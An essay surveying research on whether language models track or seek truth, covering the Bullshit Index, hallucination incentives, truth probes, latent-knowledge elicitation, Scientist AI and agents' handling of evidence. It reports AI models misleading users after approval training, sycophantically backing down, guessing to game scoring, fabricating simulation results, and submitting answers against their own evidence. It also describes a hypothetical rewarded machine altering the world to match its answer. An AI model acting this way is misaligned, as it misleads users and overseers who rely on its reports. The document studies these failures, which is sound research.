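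People often say a chatbot "hallucinates" when it gets something wrong, and some say it lies. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both words because they think lying and hallucinating each involve some concern with the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's designers built it to give the impression of describing the world accurately, rather than to actually do so. If they are right, its correct answers are as much bullshit as its mistakes, since the same process produces both.

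In the recording *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. Springer Nature Communities' reply *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* says that Hicks, Humphries and Slater think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind and possibly the hard kind.

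The soft charge requires no intentions, so it is easy, perhaps too easy, to bring against a machine. A thermometer has no regard for the truth either, but nobody calls its readings bullshit, because they depend on the temperature. "Without regard for the truth" can mean that the speaker doesn't care about truth, which was Haugeland's complaint about computers in general, or that what the speaker says doesn't depend on what is true. Only the second would make a language model worse than a thermometer, and researchers can test for it.

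Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu also accuse ChatGPT of bullshitting, but they base the charge on its designers' intentions because they don't think a model has beliefs. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) look instead at which outcomes the model itself prioritizes and how it represents the world internally. This approach is close to Dennett's, and it allowed them to quantify indifference to truth.

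### Measuring indifference and flattery

Their Bullshit Index compares a model's beliefs with its claims. To estimate a belief, Liang and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to each answer. They then calculate

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. Suppose a model gives five samples a 90% chance of containing potassium and five others a 10% chance. If it reports potassium in exactly the first five, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also reports potassium in three of the others, r falls to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5. If it reports potassium in four samples from each group, its reports have nothing to do with its beliefs, and the index is 1. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0, which fits Frankfurt's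 view that a liar is not indifferent to the truth.

In their main experiment, a model advises shoppers who can see only the prices of three products. A shopper asks about a feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. In the model's private notes on the cheapest product, the feature is listed as present, listed as absent, or left out. Liang and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after further training that rewarded them for shoppers' immediate satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

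| What the notes say about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training | Claimed it was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, and the model's claims got much worse than its beliefs did, as measured by the multiple-choice questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it. After training, more than 80% of its replies received the highest satisfaction rating, but when it misled shoppers with literally true statements, it harmed their decisions almost twice as much as before.

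The experiment shows that training for approval can detach a model's claims from its beliefs, but not that this has happened to every chatbot. Larger models did badly on a second benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 0.987 on the index. That score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used only cases in which the notes contained bad news. The model's beliefs may therefore have varied little, and a correlation is usually low when one of the two quantities hardly varies. Some of the instructions also told the model to sell the product, so it may have been playing the role of a salesman. Human judges seldom agreed on which replies counted as bullshit, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

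Sycophancy, or flattery, is one way a model's claims can differ from its beliefs. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported that chatbots which had answered correctly often backed down when a user asked whether they were sure. Training on human ratings probably contributes, since people prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the research. A sycophantic model could do fairly well on the Bullshit Index, because users are often right, and agreeing with them then produces claims that match the model's beliefs. To detect sycophancy, an experimenter has to use questions on which the user is wrong and the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

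### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains such answers in two stages, neither of which requires the model to be indifferent to truth.

The first stage is pretraining. A model that assigns a probability to every sentence can also be used to judge sentences, accepting those above some threshold and rejecting the rest. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly, a well-calibrated model generates errors at least twice as often as it would misjudge sentences in this way. A model learns to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns. But birthdays follow no pattern, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates that look as plausible as the right one. If 20% of the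 birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. In a diagram in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness".

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of getting a date right would average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

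The remedy they recommend is to penalise errors and tell the model the penalty. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's confidence is c, its expected score for answering is

c − L(1 − c)

"I don't know" scores 0, so answering pays only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, that threshold is 75%. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2.)

| Confidence | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
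|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The *Nature* version reports an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and gave no answer if they didn't. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the method improved the scores of all four models.

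Including the penalty in the question also made a difference. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scored 0.02 without this information and 0.22 with it. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they did not check their answers against each other, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. Newer models may do better, but these were among the leading ones in late 2025.

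Guessing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model is indifferent to truth. The best guess is the answer most likely to be right, so a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards a model for keeping track of the truth, though not for expressing uncertainty. A model that guesses may still register how uncertain its answer is, just as a student who bluffs in an exam may know how unsure she is.

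Some researchers think errors of this kind are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But a model that always says "I don't know" avoids falsehoods, and, as Kalai and colleagues point out, so does one that only repeats error-free text. The proof shows that a model's knowledge is limited, but a model can still seek the truth if it admits what it doesn't know.

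### Looking for truth inside the model

A model that bluffs must have some internal measure of how likely its answers are to be right, and there is evidence that models have one. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which means that answers they give a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

Researchers have also looked for truth in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They collect statements they know to be true or false, feed each one to the model and record the activations at one layer. They then train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a statement is true. Often the probe just multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with the weights chosen so that the total is high for true statements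 and low for false ones. Finally, they test the probe on new statements. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used a small neural network as the probe. It classified between 71% and 83% of statements correctly, depending on the model, when half of them were true.

A probe of this kind depends on the researchers' labels, so it may learn to pick out whatever they believe. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels in 2022 by using pairs of statements, such as "Potassium burns lilac" and "Potassium does not burn lilac". They searched the activations for a direction that gives the two statements probabilities adding up to 1, with one close to 1. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the answers from this method were on average 4% more accurate than the models' direct answers.

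Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Probes trained on affirmative sentences did badly when the researchers inserted "not", though anything that detects truth should cope with negation. They make a more fundamental criticism of the method without labels, which looks for a property that either a statement or its negation has, but not both. Other properties besides truth often fit that description, such as being what most people would agree with or what the textbook says, so consistency alone can't show which one the method has found.

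Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that keeping track of the truth might help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is an empirical question. Later work helps explain why probes fail on negated sentences. Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that activations have one direction for truth and another that reverses for negated sentences, and that probes trained only on affirmative sentences mix up the two. It is harder to rule out that a probe detects what most people would agree with instead of what is true. Doing so would take many statements that are true but widely disbelieved, and the researchers would have to know that they are true.

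### Encoding the truth and using it

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Similarly, the temperature of a chemist's burner affects the air in the next room, where a good enough instrument could read it, even though nobody in that room uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. A probe tests whether a component carries the information. To test whether the component drives behaviour, researchers have to change it and observe the effect, for example by removing it, replacing it with its value from another run, or pushing it in a chosen direction.

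In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered models' activations along a direction that separated true statements from false ones. This made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the direction affected their output, at least when the task was to judge statements. That year Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted a model's activations in a "truthful" direction while it answered questions about common misconceptions, and the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is good evidence that the activations can guide answers, but it also suggests that the model had not been making full use of them without the intervention.

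For the salt machine, an experimenter could copy the activations that record a yellow flame into a run where the flame was lilac. If those states guide the model, its report should switch from a potassium salt to a sodium salt. Its next test should also switch, from damp air, which is useless after a yellow flame, to acid. The experimenter would then change only the states that record which answer the chemist hopes for. A model guided by truth should keep its report and its choice of test. If it changed them, the first result would show only that the model uses the truth when no other answer is more attractive.

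### What correct feedback cannot guarantee

Researchers might not need to search a model's activations for its beliefs if they could reward it for reporting them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a good linesman and passes on the linesman's rare mistake is honest but not truthful. A model that bluffs by giving its best guess is also honest by this definition.

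Rewarding true answers seems to encourage honesty, because a model should earn the most reward by giving the answer it thinks most likely, but this can fail on questions the trainers can't check. The failure is a form of goal misgeneralization. Suppose a chemist trains a model to identify the contents of test tubes, using only tubes she can identify correctly herself. A model that predicts what she would conclude gets the same reward as one that reports what is in the tube. Their answers differ only on a tube that would fool her.

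The theorem generalises this case to any evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that do as well as possible in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict rather than one that is honest. A companion theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that the agent can learn. If the chemist regularly mistook slightly impure potassium salts for sodium salts, an agent that did as well as possible would have to copy her error.

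The main result shows only that training may go wrong. Its most important assumption is that the method does not favour some successful agents over others. Real training may well favour some, such as those with simpler solutions, but nobody knows whether honesty is simpler than predicting a chemist. The proof also assumes that the model and its trainers divide the world into the same variables, and that feedback depends only on the model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, which their theorem does not rule out. That gives the search for truth in the activations a practical purpose, though a probe that detected popular opinion instead of truth would bring the same problem back.

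### "Truth-seeking" as a company's and a government's term

Elon Musk announced in 2023 that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and his company xAI has described its model Grok in similar terms. In 2025 the company's published instructions for Grok linked truth-seeking with scepticism towards mainstream authority and media. But distrust of authority doesn't make a model's answers depend on the facts. In July 2025 xAI acknowledged that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what the company or Musk had said. In those cases it was looking for someone's opinion rather than for the facts. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI's risk framework uses a benchmark called MASK, which tests for honesty and so does not measure whether a model tries to find anything out.

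On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. The first requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model that met the last requirement would have scored lower on most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues surveyed. These requirements all concern the quality of answers, and a good encyclopedia could meet most of them without seeking the truth.

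### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would be excellent at estimating what is true and would have no goals. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not imitate people or try to please them. Its theories would have to explain why a sentence appears in the data. For example, "The tube contains sodium chloride" might appear in a notebook because it is true, or because the technician was in a hurry and made a mistake. Bengio's motive is safety, since a system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone. They suggest using it to speed up research and to check whether the actions of AI agents are dangerous.

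Scientist AI may not escape the problem of honest answers. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name it as an example. If no observation separates "this is true" from "people would judge this true", a system that answers questions could end up reporting either. Bengio tries to keep the two apart by treating sentences as claims, but this has to work for questions whose answers nobody can check.

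If the proposal succeeded, Scientist AI would track the truth almost entirely without seeking it. If it were told that a flame was lilac, it would give each of the two potassium salts a probability of one half. It would not order another test or mind being left in doubt. On Butlin's account, it has no goal, provided that its answers during training don't affect what data it receives. Velleman might still say that its states aim at truth, because something in the system regulates them to fit the facts. In that case, a machine could have beliefs that aim at truth without ever inquiring.

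A system without goals doesn't choose its answers for their effects, so it also has no reason to make them true by altering what they describe. A machine rewarded whenever its answer matches the contents of a test tube could answer "sodium chloride" and then add some to the tube. In Searle's terms, it would be changing the world to fit its answer, when it should be changing its answer to fit the world.

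A chemist could ask Scientist AI which test would be most informative, run the test and type in the result. She would be seeking the answer with its help. If an engineer then replaced her with a short program that always ran the recommended test, Scientist AI would not change, but the two programs together would choose informative tests, revise their answer and stop when no test could add anything. If that is seeking, the combined system does it, rather than the part that estimates the truth.

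## How AI agents treat evidence when they investigate

Scientist AI would leave someone else to choose and run the tests. An AI agent does both, so researchers can check whether it chooses tests relevant to its question and changes its answer when the results contradict it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 25,000 runs by agents working on scientific tasks, one of which closely resembles the salt example.

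### Agents at the bench

In that task, the agent has to name the unknown metal ions in a solution. It can add reagents, measure acidity, filter off a solid or run a flame test, which uses a millilitre of a limited sample. The laboratory is a simulation that calculates each result from thermodynamic data. The easiest version has three to five common candidates, and the hardest has fifteen or more, some of which react alike.

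Two of the other seven domains also require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, it works out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and in the other, a hidden resistor network from measurements. A fourth domain, planning how to synthesise a molecule, mostly requires searching through options. The remaining four, such as running a molecular simulation, mostly require carrying out a procedure correctly.

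Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds, the software that passes a model the results of its tool calls and prompts it for the next step. The agents did very well on procedural tasks with plenty of guidance. On the hardest versions of the ion and spectra tasks, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%, and the chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5% after four to six attempts.

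To study how the agents reached their answers, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 runs. It marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgment, then linked them, for example by connecting a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. A result counted as ignored if it had no link to anything later in the run.

| Pattern found in a run | All | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
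|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores a result | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| States a hypothesis without testing it | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revises a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revises a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 molecules with a certain formula, including the right answer, but then guessed structures one at a time without using the list. In another run, it proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the compound's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The model wrote that the compound was not the isopropyl ester, then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer anyway. It justified this by noting that simulations can have errors, but it did not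 check whether this one did.

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks, one or two steps were enough to improve the results. On the ion, spectra and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps.

### How much the percentages show

The 68% is the share of runs that left at least one result unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An agent that runs more tests has more chances to leave a result unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used the most tools and performed best, has the highest figure in the first row as well as the highest rate of revision. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so some of the 71% probably did nothing wrong.

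The labelling may make the agents look worse than they were. The labelling model had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure of, and a missing link counts against the agent. It also read each transcript in overlapping stretches of 20 messages, so it could easily miss the link between a result and the agent's much later use of it. Three experts who reviewed 25 transcripts agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they were checking existing labels, which is easier than finding missing ones. The labelling model was also one of the models under test. The appendix gives two figures for how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after contrary evidence: 4% of runs in one passage and 41% in a table. The main text fits the table, but the exact figures call for some caution.

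A transcript may not show what led the model to its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions but gave other reasons in their written explanations. A model could also use a result without mentioning it. This doubt is weaker in the isopropyl ester case, because the agent submitted an answer that conflicts with what it had just written.

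The general finding has some independent support. Amayuelas and colleagues cite work by Leon Engländer and others in which agents found useful information in their surroundings but failed to act on it. Bisht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of 25,000 runs, cite simulated discovery tasks in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. They suggest that the training text is part of the cause, because scientists publish their conclusions but seldom the ideas they abandoned. A model trained on published papers has therefore read very little about how people give up a hypothesis.

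None of the three models is among the strongest any longer, so newer ones may treat evidence better.

### Updating when someone asks

Filbry and colleagues tested whether models can update probabilities from experimental results, a skill that revising a belief depends on, and some models were almost perfect at it. Their test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins, so a model cannot rely on anything it has read. There are eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The model is told the starting probability of each kind, how likely each experimental result is, and the results so far. It must then state the new probabilities.

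They scored these answers by their divergence from the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives:

D = Σ p log₂(p/q)

Here p is the correct probability of each possibility and q is the model's. If p and q are equal for every possibility, D is zero. One example is the earlier case of a single yellow reading from a flame test that errs one time in ten.

| Answer | Sodium chloride | Sodium carbonate | Potassium chloride | Potassium carbonate | Divergence (bits) |
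|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Jumps to a favourite | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Rules out potassium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.42 |

The last answer looks closest to the correct one but gets the worst score, because an investigator who rules out potassium too early has no way back to it. (The score would be infinite, but Filbry and colleagues replace a zero with one in a million.)

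When five open models had to answer without reasoning first, they gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did by the end of the experiments. Three of the models also had a reasoning mode, and with it their divergence from the ideal reasoner was close to zero however many experiments they had seen. One of these three, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

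A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Models that could reason but not run code recognised this, but sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities. No other model was tested with code, so others may not do as well.

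Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. If someone gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.5, a bookmaker can sell her a bet on each for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1, whatever the weather. When three models answered related questions in separate conversations, usually more than half of their sets of answers were inconsistent in this way. When the questions came in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in thirty for Gemma-4-31B. The models could keep their probabilities consistent, but apparently only when they could see their earlier answers.

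These results are compatible with the low rates of revision. In ProteinWorld, someone else lists the hypotheses, describes what each predicts, and asks for new probabilities. In the ion task, the agent has to notice for itself that a result bears on one of its assumptions. Noticing may not be enough. In the isopropyl ester run, the model correctly judged that the evidence was against its hypothesis, but nothing prompted it to act on that judgment. People can also answer every exam question on Bayes' rule correctly and never apply it to their own suspicions. In a real investigation, nobody points out which result should change an inquirer's mind, so she has to revise without being asked.

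Some of the gap between the two studies may be due to differences between the models. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers, and it had the lowest revision rate of the three models on the scientific tasks. Reasoning therefore does not seem to be enough, although badly formatted replies affected 41% of that model's runs and may have lowered its figures.

### Writing the hypotheses down

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a newer model revises its beliefs unprompted. Takahara and Mizoguchi asked agents running on GPT-5.5 which crystal structure a simulation program predicts for each compound in a family, and what explains the pattern. An ordinary planning agent, which repeatedly makes a plan and carries it out, used 83% of its steps for tests and none to explicitly update a belief.

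They then gave GPT-5.5 a register of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a probability, which the agent can change only by attaching evidence that passes a check. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. With the register, the agent updated its beliefs after seeing evidence 78% of the time. In a study of compounds called double perovskites, for example, it gave one textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 because of the evidence. A refined version of the explanation began at 0.58 and fell to 0.18, and the agent then looked for a different kind of explanation.

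The planning agent's zero is weak evidence against it, since it had no register to write probabilities in and might have changed its mind without giving a number. There were also only three runs of each kind. A register shows when an agent changed a probability but not whether the change was the right size, because the agent itself interprets the evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may never have tested those hypotheses severely.

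In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured whether explicit hypotheses also lead to better answers. Their agents investigated simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. An agent using EvoSCM keeps several rival causal models, each specifying which variables affect which others and by what equations. It chooses an experiment for which the models predict different results, and records each prediction before running it. It then revises the models whose predictions failed, and rejects any revision that no longer fits the earlier results.

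| GPT-5.5 on the physics tasks | Ordinary agent | With EvoSCM |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 7.27% | 56.36% |
| Success in at least one of five attempts | 27.27% | 63.64% |
| Experimental episodes used | 2,206 | 1,685 |

Four other methods of improving the agent achieved first-attempt success rates of only 7% to 11%. With the older GPT-5.4, EvoSCM raised the first-attempt success rate from 1.86% to 38.08%.

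These figures count against Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that better scaffolds alone could not fix the failures. They based this conclusion on a statistical analysis in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for only 1.5%. But they had compared only two very simple scaffolds, as they acknowledge. EvoSCM is a scaffold too, and GPT-5.5 was nearly eight times as likely to succeed with it. Zhao and colleagues used different tasks and were testing their own method, so an independent trial would be valuable. Still, GPT-5.5 seems to have had much of the necessary ability already and to have used it only when the software required it.

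If so, the software is partly responsible for the revising, because it determines when to predict, compare and revise. The whole system may be what inquires, as with Scientist AI and the program that runs its recommended tests. That is a weak reason to deny that anything inquires, since many chemists would also revise their conclusions less reliably without a laboratory notebook.

### How people do on a similar task

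People also fail to revise when nothing prompts them. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule. They could suggest other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, tried sets such as 8-10-12, heard each time that they fitted, and announced the wrong rule. Only six got it right at their first announcement.

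If those two rules are the only candidates and are equally likely, testing 8-10-12 has an expected information gain of zero, because it fits both. Testing 1-2-3, which fits only one, has an expected gain of one bit. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit is often sensible. The strategy fails here because the true rule is broader than the students' guess, so every set that fits the guess also fits the rule.

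Ryan Tweney and colleagues found a simple remedy in 1980. They told participants that every set of three numbers fitted one of two rules, called DAX and MED. DAX was Wason's rule and MED covered everything else, so the problem was logically the same, but about 60% now solved it at the first attempt. Having a second rule to find gave them a reason to try numbers that did not fit the first. The rival models in EvoSCM seem to help GPT-5.5 in a similar way.

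Scientists and science students also resist contrary evidence. In 1993, Clark Chinn and William Brewer described seven ways of responding to data that conflict with a theory, only one of which is to give up the theory. Another is to reject the data as faulty, as the model did with its simulated spectrum. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out, and his colleagues were hostile for years. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the literature would probably have discarded his result. Most crystallographers were ready to discard it too, and it survived because Shechtman refused to. A group of AI agents may be less likely to include such a dissenter. When Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers tended to be similar.

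Ríos-García and colleagues contrast their agents with a human practitioner, who would adapt her reasoning to the task, but all 25,000 of their runs used AI agents. Trained chemists might do much better on the ion task, or they might also leave results unused. Without a human comparison, a low rate of revision is weak evidence that agents aren't inquiring at all. Wason's students revised too little, and they were certainly trying to find the rule. But presumably few of them would have announced a rule they had just declared wrong.

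### Whether agents are curious

The agents in these experiments received their questions from people. Amayuelas and colleagues propose five conditions an agent would need to meet for its own curiosity to guide an investigation. They suggest tests for the first four, which the salt machine can illustrate.

| Condition | How someone might test it |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the world will respond to its actions | Ask for the flame colour before it lights the sample, and score the prediction |
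| Its predictions improve because of what it is observing now | After some samples, see whether it predicts new ones better than a copy that saw none |
| It chooses actions it expects to learn from | See whether it prefers the more informative of two equally useful tests, and loses that preference when someone removes the reward for learning |
| It keeps what it has learned | Clear its current context and see whether it still predicts well, then erase its stored notes too and see whether the improvement disappears |
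| It chooses what to investigate | No test proposed; needed only for open-ended curiosity |

Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that current agents based on language models explore "stochastically" rather than curiously. Such an agent may try many things, but the numbers inside the model stay fixed throughout the investigation, and nothing directs the agent towards what would improve its predictions. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, builds a library of useful skills as it plays, but it has no component that makes predictions about the game and scores them. Amayuelas and colleagues count WorldLLM as a partial exception because it keeps written hypotheses about its surroundings, revises them, and chooses actions to test them, which satisfies the first four conditions. They know of no system that fully satisfies all five.

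One reply is that a language model does learn during an investigation, because each new result becomes part of the text it predicts from. Its predictions can improve as the text grows, which some researchers describe as implicit Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. They argue that it fails the third, because the agent does not choose its actions to bring about this improvement, and the fourth, because the learning is lost when the text no longer fits in the model's context.

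The fourth condition is reasonable for learning but too strict for inquiry. A chemist with severe amnesia could identify the salt in a tube, tell a colleague and forget the whole morning, and she would still have inquired. The third condition matters more, because a seeker has to choose acts that bear on its question. Whether an agent does this must be measured in each case and cannot be inferred from the model's fixed numbers. EvoSCM chooses experiments on which its causal models disagree, and Zhao and colleagues could pass those models to a different language model. EvoSCM appears to satisfy the first four conditions even though the language model inside it never changes.

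Chatbots also ask their users questions. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified the questions in four public collections of conversations and found that 17% to 28% were "curiosity-oriented", such as "What assumptions are you making?" Most of the rest helped with the task ("What format should I use?") or kept the conversation going ("Would you like me to continue?").

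The low percentage is weak evidence about whether the models wanted to find anything out. A model that asks about the format needs information it lacks, so its question is a good one by the ordinary standards of inquiry. Asking users about their assumptions may be more like what a teacher does to make a student think. Borah and colleagues are mainly interested in the effect on users, and they use "curiosity" only for observable behaviour. In one collection, users wrote about 11 more words after a curiosity-oriented question than after a comparable question of another kind, though this does not show that the question caused the difference. Many of the conversations involve much older models, and in one collection people wrote the assistant's replies.

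### When the answer is right anyway

Machines contributed to science long before language models did. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, worked out molecular structures from mass spectra by generating candidates and eliminating those that did not match. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported that their robot Adam had proposed which genes produce certain enzymes in yeast and tested these hypotheses by growing yeast strains. The researchers then confirmed some of the results by hand. DENDRAL and Adam had almost no information outside their specialities, but each had explicit hypotheses that a result could eliminate, and in that respect they did more of what inquiry requires than many agents with far wider knowledge.

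A discovery can also be sound when the process behind it does not resemble careful inquiry. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had derived from Volker Strassen's work of 1969. Anyone can verify the new method by working through the algebra, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it. Bisht and colleagues do not dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics. They note that proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, can accept a proof or report an error within seconds. People still have to confirm that the program checked the statement they had in mind.

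Laboratory science has no checker of this kind. Bisht and colleagues note that calculating whether a new material would be stable may take hours and give only an indirect answer, while trying to make the material may take months. Even then, someone has to work out what is in the sample. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data the following year and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought that the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and that about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known.

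Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent gets the right answer while ignoring contrary evidence, its success gives no assurance that it will solve the next problem. This worry is much more serious for A-Lab's results than for AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve drops the programs that score worst, so failure affects what it tries next, even if its language model never writes that it was mistaken. An agent identifying a salt has no automatic scorer to check its answer against what is in the tube, so if it ignores its own tests, nothing else in the system will catch the mistake.
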